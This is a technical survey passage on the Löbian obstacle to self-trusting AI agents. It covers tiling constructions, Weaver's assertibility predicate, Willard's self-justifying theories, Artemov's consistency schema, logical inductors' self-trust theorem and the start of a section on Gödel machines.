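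The device is also unsafe for some goals. Suppose a program must either press a button or hand over to a successor, and call it good* if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good*. A program that only hands over to an exact copy of itself is then good* exactly when it is provably good*. The statement that it is good* is therefore a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem, so the program counts as good* even though no program ever presses the button. The chocolate game avoids this problem because every program in the line has to take the chocolate itself.

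### Four demands

One can compare these constructions by whether they meet four requirements. The line of successors should have no end, no successor should have weaker mathematics than its parent, and the agents should believe only truths. An agent should also trust its own code, meaning it should approve an exact copy of itself and rely on what the copy proves.

| Construction | Endless tiling | No loss of strength | True beliefs | Trust in its own code |
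|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sequence T_n | fails, because every T_n is inconsistent | not applicable | no | not applicable |
| Herreshoff's sequence W_n | yes | small loss at each step, but every W_n contains every PA+k | no, each W_n proves that ZF is inconsistent | no, only in the next theory |
| Parametric polymorphism | yes, for avoiding harm | yes | yes, for every value of κ | for κ steps |
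| Model polymorphism | yes, for avoiding harm | yes | yes, if LCA(t) holds for every t | for t updates |
| "No fewer steps" rule | yes, in the game | yes | yes | approves a copy but cannot prove that it wins |
| Payor's rule | yes, in the game | yes | yes, if T is sound | approves a copy but does not rely on its proofs |

Herreshoff's sequence showed that an endless line is possible, but its false beliefs rule it out as a design. The chocolate rules satisfy the first three demands with very little machinery, but they do so in a game where one can check directly whether a program says yes to chocolate. LessWrong's entry *Tiling Agents* defines trust in a deterministic logical system as a formal proof that the conclusions of later agents will be true. By this standard, Payor's program B does not trust its successors, because it proves only that they will have proofs. A designer who believes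 T is sound can then infer that their conclusions will be true.

Parametric polymorphism comes closest to meeting all four demands, because its agents do use their successors' proofs to draw conclusions about the world, but the trust lasts only κ steps. Suppose an agent in PA_κ learns from a reliable report that an assistant with the same theory has proved A, where A does not mention κ. The agent can conclude "if κ > 0, then A", but not A, so it cannot act on the report if its rule requires a proof of A. Demski regards the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as solved by these constructions, but lists this kind of trust among the remaining concerns.

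## Systems that affirm their own soundness or consistency in a changed sense

Agents that reason in PA_κ can rely on one another's proofs only for κ steps. Other proposals keep a single system and change what it affirms about itself. For example, it might affirm that its theorems are "assertible" instead of true. Gödel's and Löb's theorems still apply, so each proposal has to give up something that people ordinarily assume when they reason.

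### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver turns his informal notion of provability into a predicate. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, not necessarily a derivation in one particular formal system. Let ■φ stand for "φ is assertible", where φ may itself contain ■. Weaver has six axioms:

- φ → ■φ, which he calls capture.
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ).
- ■(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∧ ■ψ).
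- ■(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∨ ■ψ).
- ■∀n φ(n) ↔ ∀n ■φ(n).
- ∃n ■φ(n) → ■∃n φ(n).

Weaver defends capture by arguing that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of φ can also show that φ is assertible. He leaves out the converse, ■φ → φ, which he calls release, because he considers it circular. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "ψ or not ψ" for every ψ. He chooses it because the validity of one supposed proof may depend on that of another, and if this dependence is circular, the claim that φ is assertible may have no settled truth value.

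The sentence "I am not assertible" shows why both omissions are necessary. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬■L.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬■L, by the equivalence. But capture gives ■L. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. Capture applied to ¬L gives ■¬L.
3. If ■L also held, then L ∧ ¬L would be assertible, and so would 0=1. So ■L → ■(0=1).

The reasoning stops there. ¬L is equivalent to ¬¬■L, and intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from ¬¬■L to ■L.

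With release, the system would have ■L → L. Together with ¬L this gives ¬■L, which is equivalent to L, so the system would prove both L and ¬L. With excluded middle, either ■L or ¬■L would hold. The first case gives ■(0=1) by line 3. The second gives L, which contradicts line 1, so everything follows, including ■(0=1). The system would therefore prove that 0=1 is assertible.

### A system that shows all its theorems assertible

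Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and let S⁺ be S with the axioms for ■ and with induction for formulas that contain ■. S⁺ keeps excluded middle for purely arithmetical sentences. Capture shows, for each of these axioms separately, that it is assertible, but a finite proof can do this for only finitely many of them. Weaver therefore adds one more sentence, the jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. S⁺ can then prove that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible:

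1. By the jump axiom, all the other axioms are assertible.
2. By capture, the jump axiom is assertible too.
3. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ.
4. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem of S⁺ is assertible.

This is the soundness argument for PA with "assertible" in place of "true". CT, which has a truth predicate, proves that the theorems of PA are true but cannot prove this about its own theorems. S⁺ can prove that its own theorems are assertible because it lacks release.

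S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like every theory that contains PA, it proves that, for each g, it can prove that g does not code a proof of 0=1. The statement that g does not code such a proof is therefore assertible for each g, and the axiom for "for all" gives ■Con(S⁺). Gödel's theorem prevents S⁺ from proving Con(S⁺) itself.

Any model of S becomes a model of S⁺ if we count every sentence as assertible, even 0=1. So S⁺ proves no arithmetical sentence that S does not already prove, and if S is consistent, S⁺ never proves that any given sentence is not assertible. If S⁺ could prove ¬■(0=1), it could prove its own consistency from this and the assertibility of all its theorems.

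Weaver proves a stronger guarantee from outside the system. If S is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S⁺ does not prove φ, ■φ, ■■φ or φ with any other finite number of ■ symbols in front. In his proof, he rejects sentences in stages:

- Stage 0 rejects all false sentences of arithmetic but no sentence of the form ■φ.
- Each later stage also rejects ■φ if the previous stage rejected φ.
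- A stage rejects φ → ψ if that stage or an earlier one rejects ψ but not φ.

No stage rejects an axiom of S⁺, and modus ponens never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one. Stage 0 rejects any false arithmetical sentence φ, stage 1 rejects ■φ, stage 2 rejects ■■φ, and so on, so none of these sentences is a theorem.

The consistency of S is not enough for this guarantee. If S is the theory U, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), then S⁺ proves that PA proves 0=1. It therefore proves that S⁺ also proves 0=1, and hence that 0=1 is assertible.

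In arithmetic, ■ may also lose its intended meaning. Since S⁺ proves φ ∨ ¬φ for every arithmetical φ, capture gives ■φ ∨ ■¬φ. On Weaver's reading, this means every arithmetical question has an answer with a perfect justification, whether or not anyone could find it. So "assertible" behaves more like "true" than "provable" in arithmetic.

### Is assertibility enough to license action?

Weaver lets a machine M that reasons in S⁺ follow the box rule, which says that whenever a sentence φ licenses an action, so does ■φ, the statement that φ is assertible. Suppose M may run a certain program if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA proves that, for each starting number, it can prove that the sequence reaches 0, but it does not prove the general statement. In S⁺, M can conclude that each case is assertible, and then that the general statement is assertible, so it may run the program. The rule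 also works in the other situations where Weaver found that M did not trust its own proofs.

M still cannot derive φ from ■φ. It acts on ■φ because its designer gave it the box rule, and the designer did so because S⁺ is guaranteed not to prove any false sentence assertible if S is sound. A designer who already trusts S can therefore let M act on assertibility alone, at least when the sentence that licenses the action is arithmetical. The rule permits M to act in more cases but adds nothing to its arithmetical knowledge.

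Delegating actions to a successor is harder. Weaver considers an infinite line of agents M₁, M₂, M₃, ... that share a goal G, and adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent M_i may perform an action after proving the statement that the action leads to G, preceded by κ_i copies of the symbol ■. If M₁ activates M₂, M₂ will act on a proof of such a statement with κ₂ copies. M₁ knows that whatever M₂ proves is assertible, which adds one more ■ and brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. So M₁ may activate M₂, M₂ may activate M₃, and so on without end.

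No ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms for the constants, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every number. The guarantee against false sentences covers only finite numbers of ■ symbols, so it does not cover these licences. Weaver admits that the construction is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable. The construction also doesn't prevent the procrastination paradox. M₁ has to know that M₂ will do something, but activating M₃ counts as doing something, so no agent ever has to press the button.

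Weaver also suggests the simpler solution of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean forbidding it to change certain parts of its code.

### Willard's theories without total multiplication

Dan Willard found consistent theories that prove their own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) calls them self-justifying. They use subtraction and division as basic operations and express x·y = z as a relation between three numbers. They do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that for all x and y there is a number z with x·y = z. Some prove that addition is total.

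The difference matters because repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. Doubling a number n times adds n binary digits, while squaring it n times multiplies the number of digits by about 2ⁿ. Gödel's argument uses very large numbers as codes for proofs about other proofs. Roughly speaking, a theory that cannot prove that products always exist also cannot prove that all the codes needed for the argument exist.

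Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that no proof of 0=1 exists from the theory's axioms, including this one. The diagonal lemma permits the self-reference. The theory then proves its own consistency in one line from this axiom, without deriving it from simpler ones. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, by Gödel's theorem. Willard showed from outside his theories that it produces none in them. Trust in one of these theories therefore has to rest on his argument, since the theory's one-line proof is no evidence of its consistency.

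Willard's theories also restrict what counts as a proof. Their consistency statements mainly concern semantic tableaux, a proof method that breaks sentences into their parts and does not allow lemmas to be proved and then freely applied. Ordinary proofs can be converted into tableau proofs, but the results can be so long that a theory without total multiplication cannot prove that they exist. *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (Willard 2016) studies systems that can prove fragments of their own consistency for ordinary, Hilbert-style proofs. Even for tableau proofs, a version of Gödel's second theorem can apply when multiplication is total. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard 2013) lists such a result for Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory with total multiplication.

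An agent could still know a good deal of mathematics in such a theory, because Willard can add all the universal theorems of PA as axioms. But the agent could not prove many statements of the form "for every x there is a y", including that every two numbers have a product. It often could not prove that a program halts on every input. It would also have proved only its own consistency, while trusting a successor's conclusions requires soundness.

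### Rosser's and Feferman's provability predicates

One can keep PA and change the definition of "provable", as Rosser did, instead of weakening the theory. His definition discounts a proof of φ if a smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ, which lets PA prove that 0=1 has no Rosser proof. Let k code a proof of ¬(0=1). No number above k is a Rosser proof of 0=1, because k is smaller, and PA can check one by one that no number up to k codes a proof of 0=1.

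This argument does not depend on whether the theory is really consistent. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even Robinson's arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, because the first proof of ¬(0=1) only has to come before the first proof of 0=1.

Feferman published a different definition of provability in 1960. A sentence φ is Feferman-provable in PA if, for some n, the first n axioms of PA are consistent and imply φ. If PA is consistent, then so are its first n axioms for every n, so the Feferman-provable sentences are exactly the theorems of PA. PA proves that 0=1 is not Feferman-provable, because the definition excludes any set of axioms that implies 0=1.

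The drawback is that a finite check cannot confirm a Feferman proof from the definition alone, because one must also establish that the fragment is consistent, which is a claim about all numbers. Feferman's predicate satisfies the derivability conditions D1 and D2 but not D3, so PA cannot always prove that if a sentence is Feferman-provable, then its Feferman-provability is itself Feferman-provable.

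Neither predicate lets a theory prove its own soundness. Let P be any predicate that satisfies D1, so that T proves P(φ) whenever it proves φ. Suppose T also proves P(φ) → φ for every φ.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to ¬P(R).
2. T proves P(R) → R, and therefore P(R) → ¬P(R).
3. So T proves ¬P(R), and therefore R.
4. By D1, T proves P(R), which contradicts line 3.

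Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963 that does not use D2 or D3. Weakening those conditions, as Rosser's and Feferman's definitions do, can therefore let a theory prove its "consistency", but never that whatever it proves in the new sense is true. Weaver's predicate satisfies D1 because of capture, so his system cannot include release.

### Artemov's consistency schema

Artemov keeps the usual definition of proof but expresses consistency as a schema, with one claim for each derivation. His selector proof uses an operation that takes a derivation D and selects one of PA's partial truth definitions that covers every formula in D. The operation then produces a proof that every line of D is true in this sense and that 0=1 is not.

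The dispute began in 2019, when Artemov circulated *The Provability of Consistency* and logicians discussed it on a mailing list. Heck called a theory "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, it proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1. IΣ₁, a weak theory of arithmetic, proves that every theory containing Robinson's arithmetic is Artemov consistent, even PA + "0=1". The two-case argument by which PA proves ∀g □A(g) works here too. Heck concluded that the notion is about as weak as Rosser consistency.

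Artemov replied that he had discussed this notion in his paper only to reject it. Heck answered that the proof in the paper was simply an informal proof of the same claim. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought logicians had long known this kind of result, and compared it with Michael Detlefsen's earlier attempt to use Rosser predicates against the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, is more favourable and accepts that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent.

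Artemov agrees that the two-case operation proves the schema, but he does not count it as a proof of consistency, because it would work even if the theory were inconsistent. He calls such operations "gerrymandered" in his 2026 survey and excludes them by requiring an informal mathematical proof that each derivation is free of contradiction. He answers the objection that this brings in an informal judgment by saying that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs one too, since logicians have to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not.

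The reply is fair, but the two judgments play different roles. Once logicians have agreed that Con(PA) expresses consistency, any proof of it counts as a proof of consistency. On Artemov's approach, someone can fix the schema and prove every instance of it in PA without having proved consistency. His preferred operation also doesn't separate good theories from bad ones by itself, since he extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including U, which proves the formula ¬Con(U). He grants that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

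Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) separates the two kinds of operation more formally. The two-case operation exists for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. The better kind requires a procedure that takes any finite set of the theory's axioms and constructs a proof, within the theory, that they are consistent. The operation finds the axioms used in a given derivation and applies this procedure to them. PA and ZF both have such a procedure. Grobner does not regard the result as a challenge to Gödel's theorem. He describes it as a kind of proof stronger than checking each case separately but weaker than proving Con(T).

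### What the schema allows and what it does not

In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) uses the schema to explain which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out, a question Lev Beklemishev had put to him. A selector proof is compact if PA proves that all the individual proofs use axioms from one finite fragment of PA. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite fragments, so it can turn a compact proof of the schema into a proof of Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact proofs of the schema. Artemov's own proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require more of PA's induction axioms.

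Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA also cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

1. Then PA proves that, for every x, it can prove that x is not a proof of 0=1 in PA + Con(PA).
2. A proof of □(0=1) in PA would yield a proof of 0=1 in PA + Con(PA). So PA also proves that, for every x, it can prove that x is not a PA-proof of □(0=1).
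3. If some x were a PA-proof of □(0=1), PA could verify this by calculation. With line 2, PA would then prove a contradiction. So PA proves □□(0=1) → □(0=1).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □(0=1), the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

In the selector sense, PA can prove the consistency of some stronger theories, including PA with a restricted consistency statement called slow consistency. Gadsby adds that it is unclear whether all the selector proofs his method provides meet Artemov's informal requirement.

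Artemov argues from his result that a theory can serve as its own "trusted core", without an endless tower of reflection principles, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. But he also proves that selector proofs add no theorems to PA. They can give an agent a separate assurance about each fully written-out proof, but it could already get that by checking the proof. They don't give it the general statement it needs to approve a successor, so the Löbian obstacle is as strong as before.

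### Löb-safe logics

Philosophers and computer scientists usually describe an agent's knowledge and belief with modal logics, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard logics fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem then holds for belief if the logic has three further features:

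- An agent that believes φ → ψ and believes φ also believes ψ.
- An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ. This is positive introspection.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic. This is the rule of necessitation.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, has all three. It also has an axiom that agents do not believe contradictions, and this is enough for a collapse:

1. ¬B(0=1), by the consistency axiom.
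2. So B(0=1) → 0=1, because the first part is false.
3. The agent believes line 2, by necessitation.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes 0=1, which contradicts line 1.

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, fails in the same way. One of its axioms is that whatever an agent knows is true (Kφ → φ), so by Löb's theorem the agent would know every sentence.

Ahrenbach considers dropping the axiom that knowledge is true, but says this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy, so he drops positive introspection instead. In his main system, knowledge is true and implies belief, and beliefs are consistent. An agent that believes φ must also regard it as possible that it knows φ. A stronger condition, that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would restore positive introspection. Ahrenbach also gives a second system with a weaker link between belief and knowledge.

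Losing introspection may be realistic for people, who do not always know what they believe, but it is less plausible for a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of a known program. If the machine has proved φ, it can check the proof and conclude that it has proved φ. Condition D3 expresses this ability, and PA satisfies it automatically.

Ahrenbach does not discuss a more serious difficulty. His logics keep both Kφ → φ and the rule that agents know every theorem. Montague's argument derives a contradiction from these two assumptions, without using introspection, if the language contains a sentence φ equivalent to ¬Kφ. If the agent knows φ, then φ is true, so the agent does not know it. This proves ¬Kφ, and therefore φ. Since φ is a theorem, the agent knows it by necessitation, which contradicts ¬Kφ. Ahrenbach's systems avoid Löb's theorem, but they are consistent only if the language excludes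 such sentences, and he insists that a logic for reflective agents must allow self-reference.

This argument does not refute the part of his proposal that concerns only belief. Its first step fails for a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe this", because beliefs may be false. Such an agent can have consistent beliefs and reason about them, as long as it does not assume that they are all true.

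## Reasoners with probabilities: logical inductors and self-trust

Montague's argument and Löb's theorem apply to reasoners that either believe a sentence or do not. Most people trust their own judgment in a weaker way, expecting to be right much of the time. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences can express this kind of trust. Researchers at MIRI proved in 2013 that such a reasoner can know its own probabilities almost exactly, and in 2016 produced an algorithm that also trusts its future probabilities.

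### Knowing one's own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász added a symbol P to a formal language, to stand for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to sentences of that same language. Let Pr(φ) be the probability the reasoner actually assigns to φ. Their reflection schema is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b") = 1.

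So if the reasoner gives φ a probability between a and b, it is certain that it does.

A probabilistic liar sentence shows why the schema uses intervals instead of exact values. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5". If the reasoner knew exactly what probability it gave G, a contradiction would follow. If that probability were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of G and so give it probability 1. If it were 0.5 or more, the reasoner would be certain that G is false and so give it probability 0.

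Under the schema, Pr(G) is 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. But it need not be certain which side of 0.5 the value is on, because no interval that ends at 0.5 has 0.5 strictly inside it. It can therefore give G a probability of 0.5. In effect, it gives half of its probability to non-standard models in which P(⌜G⌝) falls short of 0.5 by less than any positive fraction.

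The reasoner can still be wrong about its own probabilities by such a tiny amount. If G is instead equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", the schema forces Pr(G) to be 1, so the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is below 1. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on truth, because a symbol in the language can describe the reasoner's probabilities to any desired precision.

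The proof uses a fixed-point theorem. It pairs each coherent assignment of probabilities with the set of all assignments that are certain of the interval facts about it. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and such an assignment satisfies the schema. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the proof does not show how to compute this assignment. No program could compute it exactly if the language includes PA, because a coherent assignment gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and no program can separate these two sets.

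The schema also doesn't make the reasoner defer to its own probabilities. The first liar sentence, G, is false if P(⌜G⌝) is at least 0.5, so its probability conditional on that is 0. The system is also still subject to the procrastination paradox.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues for stating principles about self-knowledge with a truth predicate, so that the condition becomes "if it is true that φ has at least this probability". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem for sentences such as "this sentence is probably true", which resemble Henkin's sentence.

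### Prices and traders

A reasoner also needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1+1=2 implies φ, and a sentence cannot be more probable than anything it implies. The reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1+1=2 before calculating the digit.

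*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. A theorem prover gradually publishes the theorems of a theory such as PA. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. An efficient trader is a program that computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

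Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true by considering every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed limit but can rise without bound. For example, suppose the price of 1+1=2 stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than a fixed sum, and gains 50 cents a day once the prover has published the theorem.

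A trader can also profit from sentences that the theory never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents together cost $5. After the prover publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment of truth values.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every theorem prover, some program computes the prices of a logical inductor. In their definition, the number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, traders could buy the liar sentence "my price is below 50 cents" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would balance their orders. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another makes no trade at some price in between.

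Each day, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget and combines them into a single trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such prices exist. This time a program can find them, because each day's prices cover only finitely many sentences and only need to be approximately right.

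The inductor learns patterns that the theorem prover is too slow to confirm. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and PA can prove it by running the program. If the nth sentence's price on day n were repeatedly well below $1, a trader could profit by buying a share each time and waiting for the proof. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof appears long after day n.

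### Confidence that no contradiction will turn up

The same reasoning applies to consistency. Let C(k) be the sentence "no PA-proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction", and let P_n(φ) be the price of φ on day n. For every computable function f,

P_n(C(f(n))) approaches 1 as n grows.

PA proves each of these sentences if it is consistent. The function f can grow extremely fast, because the inductor has to write down only the definition of f, not its value. An inductor based on PA comes to trust a stronger theory such as ZFC in the same way, if ZFC is consistent.

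A program that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would also satisfy this condition, but it could keep trusting an inconsistent theory for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor does better. If an efficient program can generate a list of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

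If PA is sound, the price of Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. It stays below 1 because a trader with one dollar can buy shares in ¬Con(PA), spending 50 cents when their price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase gets at least one share. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so there always remains an assignment in which these shares are worth $1 each. If their price fell towards 0, the trader could buy any number of them for at most $1 in total, and so would exploit the market.

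A logical inductor can therefore become confident in each instance of a universal sentence without becoming confident in the sentence itself. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can become certain of every true universal sentence by seeing more and more of the sentence's instances and also be coherent in the limit. An inductor based on U, the consistent theory that proves itself inconsistent, becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any computable bound, but the probability it assigns to Con(U) goes to 0.

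A designer who accepts reflection for PA can still add it to an inductor. Conditioning an inductor's prices on new axioms that are consistent with its theory gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, so conditioning on more and more instances of RFN(PA) gives an inductor for PA+1. The designer has to justify this step on grounds other than the original market's prices, because its price for the consistency of PA does not converge to 1.

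### Trust in later prices

An inductor also learns about its own prices, with errors that shrink over time. For each day n, there is a liar sentence equivalent to "my price on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the sentence's price on day n approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

The inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to give that sentence on a later day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows with an example that this is weaker than trust. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 50 per cent and expect to learn later whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability is also 50 per cent, but it doesn't trust its later self.

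The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let φ_n be a sentence that an efficient program can write down for each day n, p_n a probability and f(n) a later day. Let H_n be a number that measures whether the price of φ_n on day f(n) will exceed p_n. It is 0 if the later price is at most p_n and 1 if the later price exceeds p_n by at least a small margin δ_n, and it rises steadily in between. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, and let E_n be the value the inductor expects on day n. Then

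E_n(1(φ_n) · H_n) ≳ p_n · E_n(H_n),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short shrinks to 0 as n grows. Dividing both sides by E_n(H_n), when this is not too close to 0, gives the rough version

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above p, is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor currently gives φ a probability of 30 per cent, and gives a 20 per cent probability to later putting φ above 95 per cent. Ignoring the error terms and the margin, it must give at least 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent to the case in which its later probability is that high and φ is true. This leaves at most 1 per cent for the case in which its later probability is that high and φ is false. It also leaves at most 30 − 19 = 11 per cent for the case in which φ is true and the later probability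 is 95 per cent or lower. The later probability has an 80 per cent chance of being 95 per cent or lower, so φ is at most 11/80, or about 14 per cent, likely if that happens.

The gradual measure H_n is necessary because of liar sentences. Let φ be "my price for φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes exactly that this price will be above 50 cents, then φ is false under that supposition, and deferring to the later price would be wrong. The theorem still holds with H_n because the inductor expects the later price to be so close to 50 cents that H_n is nearly 0, which makes both sides of the inequality nearly 0 too.

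### Why Löb's theorem does not rule this out

The self-trust theorem is about the prices the inductor sets, not about what its theory, PA, proves. The inductor never proves that its later beliefs are true, and PA still proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

Löb's argument fails if "the later price of φ exceeds 95 cents" replaces □φ. The argument relies on D2, which says that a reasoner who believes φ → ψ and φ also believes ψ. But if φ → ψ and φ are each more than 95 per cent likely, it follows only that ψ is more than 90 per cent likely. Raising the threshold to certainty would restore D2, but then the reasoner would have to know its own probabilities exactly, and liar sentences prevent that. Ahrenbach avoided Löb's theorem for all-or-nothing belief by giving up positive introspection, whereas an inductor keeps approximate versions of both positive introspection and D2.

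The sentence at the centre of Löb's proof has a counterpart, L, for logical inductors. When the conclusion is 0=1, L is equivalent to "if the later price of L exceeds 95 cents, then 0=1". Since 0=1 is false, this is the liar sentence "my later price will be at most 95 cents". The price of L settles near 95 cents, and no contradiction follows.

Setting φ to 0=1 in the self-trust inequality gives something close to a consistency statement. The left side is then nearly 0, so the inductor must expect that the probability it later assigns to 0=1 will not noticeably exceed p. Gödel's theorem forbids only a proof of the general statement, whereas this expectation concerns one specified day at a time. Running the algorithm for that day could determine within PA whether the expectation is correct, just as PA can prove □_k φ → φ for a fixed k.

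### From trust in later beliefs to trust in a successor

Graded belief allows a form of self-trust that proof forbids, but the theorems only describe what happens as the number of days grows, and they give no useful bound on how long this takes. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and leave the other days unchanged, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about an agent's single irreversible decision on day 23, and in this respect a logical inductor offers less than the proofs that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

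Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its computing time inefficiently and doesn't select which questions are worth thinking about. They present it as an idealised standard that could help in designing practical systems.

The self-trust theorem also covers only later prices from the same algorithm, so it doesn't apply to an agent that replaces itself with a different program. An inductor can learn to trust another program from its record, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If all the other program's claims are theorems and an efficient program can generate them, the inductor's prices for those claims approach $1. But an agent usually wants a successor because it can find things that the agent can't generate efficiently, and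 the guarantee doesn't cover those claims.

An agent that completely trusted its successor's statements would still not know when to let the successor act. Suppose an agent leaves a button unpressed whenever it thinks someone will probably press it later. If nobody ever does, the prover can publish, for each day, that the button was not pressed, but it may never refute "someone will eventually press the button". Traders who sell shares in this sentence then have no guaranteed profit, so the theorems above do not force its price down. A rule for action would need separate protection against procrastination. In 2015 Demski left open a concern about self-trust, which logical induction therefore addresses for beliefs but not for actions.

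Recent work applies the same ideas to agents that interact. Levine suggests using logical induction for an agent that, unlike FairBot, has to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before any proof is available.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict a world containing other agents like themselves. Each agent averages the predictions of many possible worlds, some of which must contain agents that use the same average. To describe such worlds, the paper introduces an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about this average. The average depends on worlds that can consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers have to agree with predictions that depend on those answers. The paper notes that the existence of such an oracle is "not guaranteed" and so needs a separate argument, as did the existence of the probabilities in the 2013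 schema.

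## The Gödel machine and its successors that test instead of prove

A logical inductor changes its beliefs but not the program that produces them. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it the Gödel machine because, like Gödel's sentences, it refers to itself. Several recent programs are named after it, but they evaluate their rewrites with tests instead of proofs.

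### The solver, the searcher and the target theorem

A Gödel machine runs for a limited number of time steps, which it may or may not know in advance. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and its outputs can affect its environment. A utility function u measures how well things are going for it, usually as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. Its program has two parts:

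- The problem solver chooses the outputs. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one.
- The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

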